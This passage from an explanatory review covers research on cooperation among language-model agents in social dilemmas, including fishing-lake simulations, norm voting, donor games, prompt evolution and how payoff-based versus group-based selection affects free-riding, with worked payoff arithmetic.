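One DeepSeek agent could not save the lake from four overfishers, just as Claude could not save the orchard. Four DeepSeek agents could sustain the lake despite one overfisher, and they also changed its behaviour. After the first catch, they proposed a limit of 10 tons each, and GPT-4o mini agreed on condition that everyone else did the same. With two overfishers, one run lasted 12 months and the others lasted three and four.

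Curvo and colleagues take this as evidence that stronger models can influence weaker ones. The effect seems to depend on which stronger model is used. Four GPT-4-turbo agents grouped with one GPT-4o mini agent lasted only 3.7 months, although GPT-4-turbo agents survived all year when grouped only with each other.

GPT-4o mini may also have been more confused than selfish. When the prompt stated how much each agent could catch without shrinking the stock, groups made up entirely of GPT-4o mini agents lasted the full 12 months and caught the maximum possible. Talking to DeepSeek may have helped mainly because they learned that number. The agents in OpenHarvest already knew that stripped patches don't grow back, so the same information would probably have helped them less. They also had no way to agree on a limit.

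### Societies that vote on a norm

Agents can agree on a limit without a conversation. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (AAMAS, May 2026), Gupta, Zhong and colleagues had societies of language-model agents propose fishing rules and vote on one each round. Agents could see the efforts and earnings of some of their peers and pay to punish them. Nobody told them how effort turned into fish, and agents that earned too little starved. The researchers ran each of seven models separately for up to 50 rounds, with starting beliefs that were altruistic, selfish or mixed.

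In a lake where fish grew back slowly, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o tended to last longer with altruistic beliefs, while smaller models collapsed early with either type of belief. When the fish grew back three times as fast, smaller models often did better with selfish beliefs, because altruistic agents sometimes caught too little and starved. Gupta and colleagues measure survival time until the first agent starves, so it can be short because agents fished too little or too much.

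In the richer lake, the choice of model explained 28% of the variation in survival, while the starting beliefs explained 2%. DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit, but Claude and GPT-4o usually lasted about 30 rounds. In the slower lake, the choice of model explained only 6% of the variation, and just one pair of models differed significantly.

For three of the models, Gupta and colleagues also removed the vote, the information about peers, or both:

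| What agents had | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither | 16.2 |
| Information about peers only | 17.6 |
| Vote only | 27.1 |

How much voting helped depended on the model. With only a vote, GPT-4o societies lasted 16.7 rounds, about as long as the average society with neither, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B societies averaged 32.3. Societies that started with selfish beliefs and had only a vote still lasted 38.2 rounds on average.

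## What spreads when higher-earning agents are copied

The agents in the lake and orchard environments were not replaced, however little they earned. In practice, people replace low-earning agents with copies of higher-earning ones, which is called payoff-based selection. This selection depends on earnings across groups as well as within them, so it can favour contributors even though a free-rider always earns more than the contributors in its own group. Cooperation often won in the simulated prisoner's dilemma tournaments, and in the collective-risk experiment a different model spread when the population grew from six agents to 30.

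### Free-riders lead in every group

In this example, two groups play the five-agent game from the Schelling diagram, with 20 tokens per agent and a marginal return of 0.32. Four agents contribute everything in one group, and only one does in the other.

| | Contributor's payoff | Free-rider's payoff | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four contributors, one free-rider | 25.6 | 45.6 | 148 |
| One contributor, four free-riders | 6.4 | 26.4 | 112 |
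| Average over both groups | 21.76 | 30.24 | 130 |

Within each group, a free-rider earns 20 tokens more than a contributor. But most contributors are in the richer group and most free-riders are in the poorer one, so across both groups free-riders earn only 8.48 tokens more on average.

If we add two more groups, one of five contributors who earn 32 tokens each and one of five free-riders who earn 20 each, contributors now earn more on average. Across all four groups, they average 26.88 tokens and free-riders average 25.12, even though each free-rider in the two mixed groups still earns 20 tokens more than the contributors in the same group.

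### How closely cooperators must be grouped

Contributing costs an agent 13.6 tokens, and each partner that contributes adds 6.4. If contributors have on average *d* more contributing partners than free-riders have, they earn more on average when

6.4 × *d* > 13.6

so *d* must be above 2.125. Each agent has four partners, so the share of contributors among a contributor's partners must be at least 0.53 higher than among a free-rider's.

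In the two groups above, contributors have 2.4 contributing partners on average and free-riders have 1.6. This difference of 0.8 is far too small for contributors to earn more than free-riders. Across all four groups, the averages are 3.2 and 0.8, and the difference of 2.4 is just large enough.

0.53 is also the lowest chance of another round at which the all-stop-for-good rule can sustain cooperation. Both thresholds are 13.6/25.6, which is what an agent loses by contributing divided by what it gains from four contributing partners, and both measure how reliably its cooperation must be returned. In a repeated game the same partners return it later, whereas in separate groups even unconditional contributors, who don't respond to what others do, can come out ahead if enough of them end up together.

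Forming groups at random isn't enough for contributing to spread. Some groups will have many contributors by chance, but in a large population contributors and free-riders still have the same number of contributing partners on average, so free-riders earn the full 13.6 tokens more. *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations* (2012) gives the classic result for random groups: cooperation takes over only if the group has fewer members than the benefit of cooperating divided by its cost. When members split the benefit equally, this condition means a marginal return above 1, where even a selfish agent would contribute.

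In that paper's simulations, the limit was nine members. Agents that punished free-riders raised it to about 14, but only if the starting population contained no agents that punished contributors. When both kinds of punisher were equally common at the start, their effects could cancel out.

### Copying the best agents or the best group

Suppose a developer wants ten agents for the next round of testing and must choose from the two groups in the table. If it keeps the five highest earners and copies each once, all ten are free-riders, because even the free-riders in the poor group (26.4) earn more than the contributors in the rich group (25.6). If it instead keeps the group with the higher total and copies each member once, eight of the ten contribute.

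Copying groups soon runs into a different problem, because selection between groups works only while they differ, and copying the group with the higher total makes them more alike. The two new groups are identical, with four contributors and one free-rider each, so the developer can't use their totals to choose between them. The developer could reshuffle the ten agents, but this helps only if both free-riders land in the same group, which happens four times in nine. The other group then consists entirely of contributors, and copying it removes free-riding until a new free-rider appears.

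### Model-written strategies in groups of four and 64

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users whose AI assistants met in randomly formed groups. For each game, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 "collective" strategies for the assistants, from prompts with words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and 512 "selfish" ones, from prompts with words such as "opportunistic". A game lasted 20 rounds, and assistants saw only how many of the others had cooperated in the previous round.

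After each generation of games, every user compared payoffs with one random peer and could copy that peer's model and attitude. The user's assistant then drew a new strategy for that model and attitude rather than copying the peer's strategy, which users can rarely see. Payoff differences had a mild effect on copying. A user copied a peer with the same payoff half the time, and a peer with the largest possible lead 73% of the time. A small share of users also switched model or attitude at random.

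The table shows the populations after 2,000 generations. Group earnings are scaled from 0% (the worst possible total) to 100% (the best).

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Group earnings, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Group earnings, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

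In the collective-risk game, at least half the group must cooperate in a round for everyone to receive the benefit. Populations playing in groups of 64 scored 23%, about the same as a group in which nobody ever cooperates, which scores 24%. Complete free-riding scores above the minimum because the worst possible outcome is for 31 agents to cooperate and fall one short, so the 23% is not evidence of a better result than the 4% in the public goods game. GPT's selfish strategies made up 80% of these populations.

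Collective strategies cooperate too much in this game. When more than half of a group already cooperates, an assistant that stops cooperating earns more without risking the benefit. Users who copy high earners therefore switch to selfish strategies, until too few assistants cooperate to secure the benefit.

Willis and colleagues think cooperation survived better in groups of four because small groups are more likely to consist entirely of collective assistants, and such groups earn more. But the groups formed at random, so unconditional cooperators would lose in groups of four too. The explanation works only if the strategies also react to what their partners do.

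Gemini's collective strategies in the public goods game came closest to a rule that cooperates in the first round and afterwards only if all three partners have just cooperated. Compare an assistant that follows this rule with one that never cooperates, at the study's marginal return of 0.5. The rule costs half a point in the first round. If all three partners follow it too, it earns 1 extra point in each of the other 19 rounds, and otherwise it earns the same as free-riding. If a share *x* of the population follows the rule and everyone else free-rides, the rule therefore does better when

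19 × *x*³ > 0.5

or when *x* is above about 30%. In groups of 64, all 63 partners would have to follow the rule, and *x* would have to be above 95%. In a small group, a conditional cooperator has a fair chance of meeting only its own kind and can stop cooperating when it doesn't. Claude's and GPT's collective strategies were closer to a rule that continues if even one partner cooperates, which leaves them easier to exploit.

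A further test by Willis and colleagues fits this explanation. They expected lucky groupings to matter more when each assistant played few games per generation, but the number of games made little difference. The strength of the pressure to copy did affect the results, although larger groups carried more risk at every strength they tried.

The labels are only a rough guide to what the assistants did. In the shared-resource game with groups of four, 44% of users had selfish assistants, yet the groups earned 91% of the possible range. Nearly all of those assistants used Gemini's selfish strategies, and Gemini did well in groups of four with any mix of attitudes. In February 2026, Willis and colleagues reported that newer models tended to produce worse outcomes than older ones when told to put individual gain first, but the abstract of the later version doesn't repeat this claim.

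### A donor game over ten generations

Selecting individuals can also increase cooperation if generous agents receive more than others. More generally, according to Gupta and colleagues, copying high earners can spread a norm that benefits the group when following the norm also benefits the individual.

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2025) is an early demonstration that used models now long out of date. Twelve agents running on the same model each started with 10 units of a resource and played 12 rounds. In each round they formed pairs, and one agent in each pair, the donor, decided how much to give up. The other, the recipient, received twice that amount. Before deciding, the donor saw how much the recipient had given when it was last a donor, and to whom. It also saw how much that earlier partner had given before then, and so on, up to three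 steps back.

After the game, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own and joined them for the next game. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations, five times for each of three models:

| Model | Trend over five runs | Change in share donated per generation, best run | Generations in which survivors were increasingly generous, best run |
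|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | More cooperation | +4.35% | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear trend | +1.23% | not given |
| GPT-4o | Less cooperation | −1.65% | 2 |

Average final resources differed greatly between models. Vallinder and Hughes plotted them on axes that reach 6,000 for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o. Claude's runs also differed widely from each other, which suggests that small initial differences had large effects.

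Claude agents began with more generous donations, and the more generous agents among them were more likely to survive. That can happen only if other agents give less to free-riders than to donors. Claude's strategies included increasingly elaborate rules for doing this, based partly on how a recipient's own past recipients had treated others. In another version, agents could also spend some of their own resources to take resources away from another agent. This further increased cooperation among Claude agents, but Gemini and GPT-4o agents did not use the option successfully.

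Claude might have become more generous even without selection, because new agents wrote their own strategies and the model may tend to make any strategy it reads a little kinder. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* that Vallinder and Hughes can't rule this out, and their own experiment suggests how large such an effect could be.

Pilgrim and colleagues had 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. The copies differed only in their system prompts, the instructions a model reads before each question. In two markets, every answer earned 100 units. A wrong answer cost 500 units in one market, and each token of text the agent wrote cost 1 unit in the other. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable agents at random, and Claude rewrote that agent's prompt "with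 variation" to create a replacement. The agents never learned about the payments. In a third condition without payments, the researchers replaced two agents at random each round.

| Condition | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

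Accuracy also rose without selection, by about half as much. With ten runs, Pilgrim and colleagues couldn't distinguish this smaller rise from chance, but they also couldn't rule out that rewriting alone improves the prompts. The donor game had no similar control, so it is hard to know how much of Claude's growing generosity came from selection and how much from rewriting.

This market isn't a social dilemma, because no agent's answer affects another's earnings. But it shows that selecting individuals by their earnings can destroy a trait nobody meant to lose. Errors carried no penalty, but agents with short answers saved money, and short answers were usually wrong, so accuracy collapsed. Selection also reduced variety quickly. In eight of the ten runs where tokens cost money, all 20 final agents descended from just one of the original 20. If this happened in a population of several groups,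 selection between the groups would soon have few differences to act on.

GPT-4o doesn't always become less cooperative under selection. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, prompts in English, French and Hindi spread and mutated for 100 generations among 50 GPT-4o agents. The paper reports that cooperation lasted in every language and on every network, though its stability depended heavily on the network's structure. These agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so they could respond directly to a defection, while a donor in the donor game has to rely on what it knows of the recipient's reputation.

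### Teams that compete

A theory about human evolution, called super-additive cooperation, holds that repeated play and competition between groups each do little for cooperation alone but promote it well when combined. It comes from simulations of two-player games in which players can transfer resources to each other at double their value.

With repeated interaction alone, generous reciprocators spread but never lasted once the simulation allowed players that reciprocate halfway. Such a player gives more than an uncooperative partner gave and less than a cooperative partner gave. Fischbacher and Gächter's average student is a mild example, giving more than the others do when they give less than 1.7 tokens and less than they do when they give more. Halfway reciprocators displaced the generous ones, and stingier players then displaced the halfway reciprocators.

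Competition between groups was also unreliable at sustaining cooperation by itself, because groups soon became nearly identical. It supported cooperation only when few members moved between groups (8 of 24 per generation, not 16), the result of a contest depended strongly on which group was richer, and members moved before they played, so that a group still held its gains when it competed. When both mechanisms operated, cooperation within groups evolved under a much wider range of conditions. Players stayed uncooperative towards other groups, and a behavioural experiment in Papua New Guinea found the same pattern.

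Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested the idea in a prisoner's dilemma tournament with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Six agents running on the same model played under three conditions, five times each:

| Condition | Matches | Goal in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated play only | 15, all pairs | Highest personal score |
| Team competition only | 9, against the other team of three | Highest group score |
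| Both | 15, all pairs, in two teams of three | Highest group and personal score |

Agents could leave a match early, but each had a limited number of rounds for the whole tournament. Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 cooperated most when the two mechanisms were combined, both over all rounds and in their first round with a new partner. The third model, Cogito 14B, cooperated more in general, especially with team competition alone. Tonini and Galke think this may reflect a weaker understanding of the game.

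The tournament doesn't test the theory's main mechanism, because no team or agent ever replaced another. Tonini and Galke instead changed the agents' goal, which left little dilemma between teammates. Two teammates together earn 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does, so cooperating raises the team's score whatever the other does. Six of the 15 matches in the combined condition were between teammates, and higher cooperation in those six could explain the rise in the overall average.

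The first-round result is harder to explain this way, since the prompt hid who the partner was until the second round. But two of an agent's five partners were teammates in the combined condition, compared with none under team competition alone. An agent that knew this had more reason to cooperate in the first round.

### Individual results or group results

People who build agents mostly select them by individual results. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the usual way of evolving prompts, in which those that perform well on a task survive and a language model then merges or varies them. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) applies evolutionary theory to whole models, which developers copy, modify or abandon, and takes benchmark performance as the measure of success. A benchmark score reflects what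 a model can do by itself, so free-riding on other models doesn't lower it.

Some developers do use group results. *C-Evolve* (Li et al., 2026) evolves prompts whose answers are combined by vote. It scores each prompt by the average performance of all the groups it has taken part in, smoothed over time, instead of by its individual performance. With the small model Qwen3-8B, this method scored 4.95 percentage points higher than an earlier method on a test of questions that require several documents, and 2.73 points higher on a test of following instructions.

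Scoring each agent by its group's average would have a strong effect in a social dilemma. In the two groups at the start, members of the rich group earn 29.6 tokens on average and members of the poor group 22.4. With group scoring, contributors would average 28.16 and free-riders 23.84, which reverses their ranking. The ranking would reverse even in random groups, because each contributor raises its group's average by 2.4 tokens. The agents whose prompts Li et al. evolved did not face such a dilemma, because they all worked towards the same answer and none could gain by letting the others do the work.

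Companies face a similar choice between individual and group selection when they assess and reward staff. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Business* (2012) cites an egg-production experiment to illustrate how powerful group selection can be, and says nobody had systematically compared the two kinds of selection across different games.

There is less evidence about how users choose assistants. Willis and colleagues assume that users copy peers who earn more, and acknowledge that this leaves out brand loyalty and switching costs. If this assumption is right, users select assistants by individual results, meaning what an assistant earned for its own user, without considering what it cost other users.

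Agents may increasingly choose their own partners, which could bring cooperators together without anyone selecting groups. *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026) notes that existing methods rank possible partners by ability, cost or past performance. It tested whether language-model agents prefer partners with a personality like their own, and found that they did not. Conscientious agents mostly passed over other conscientious agents and recruited vigilant or open ones. Personality isn't the same as willingness to contribute, but if agents pick partners unlike themselves, contributors are unlikely to get the extra 2.125 contributing partners they need.
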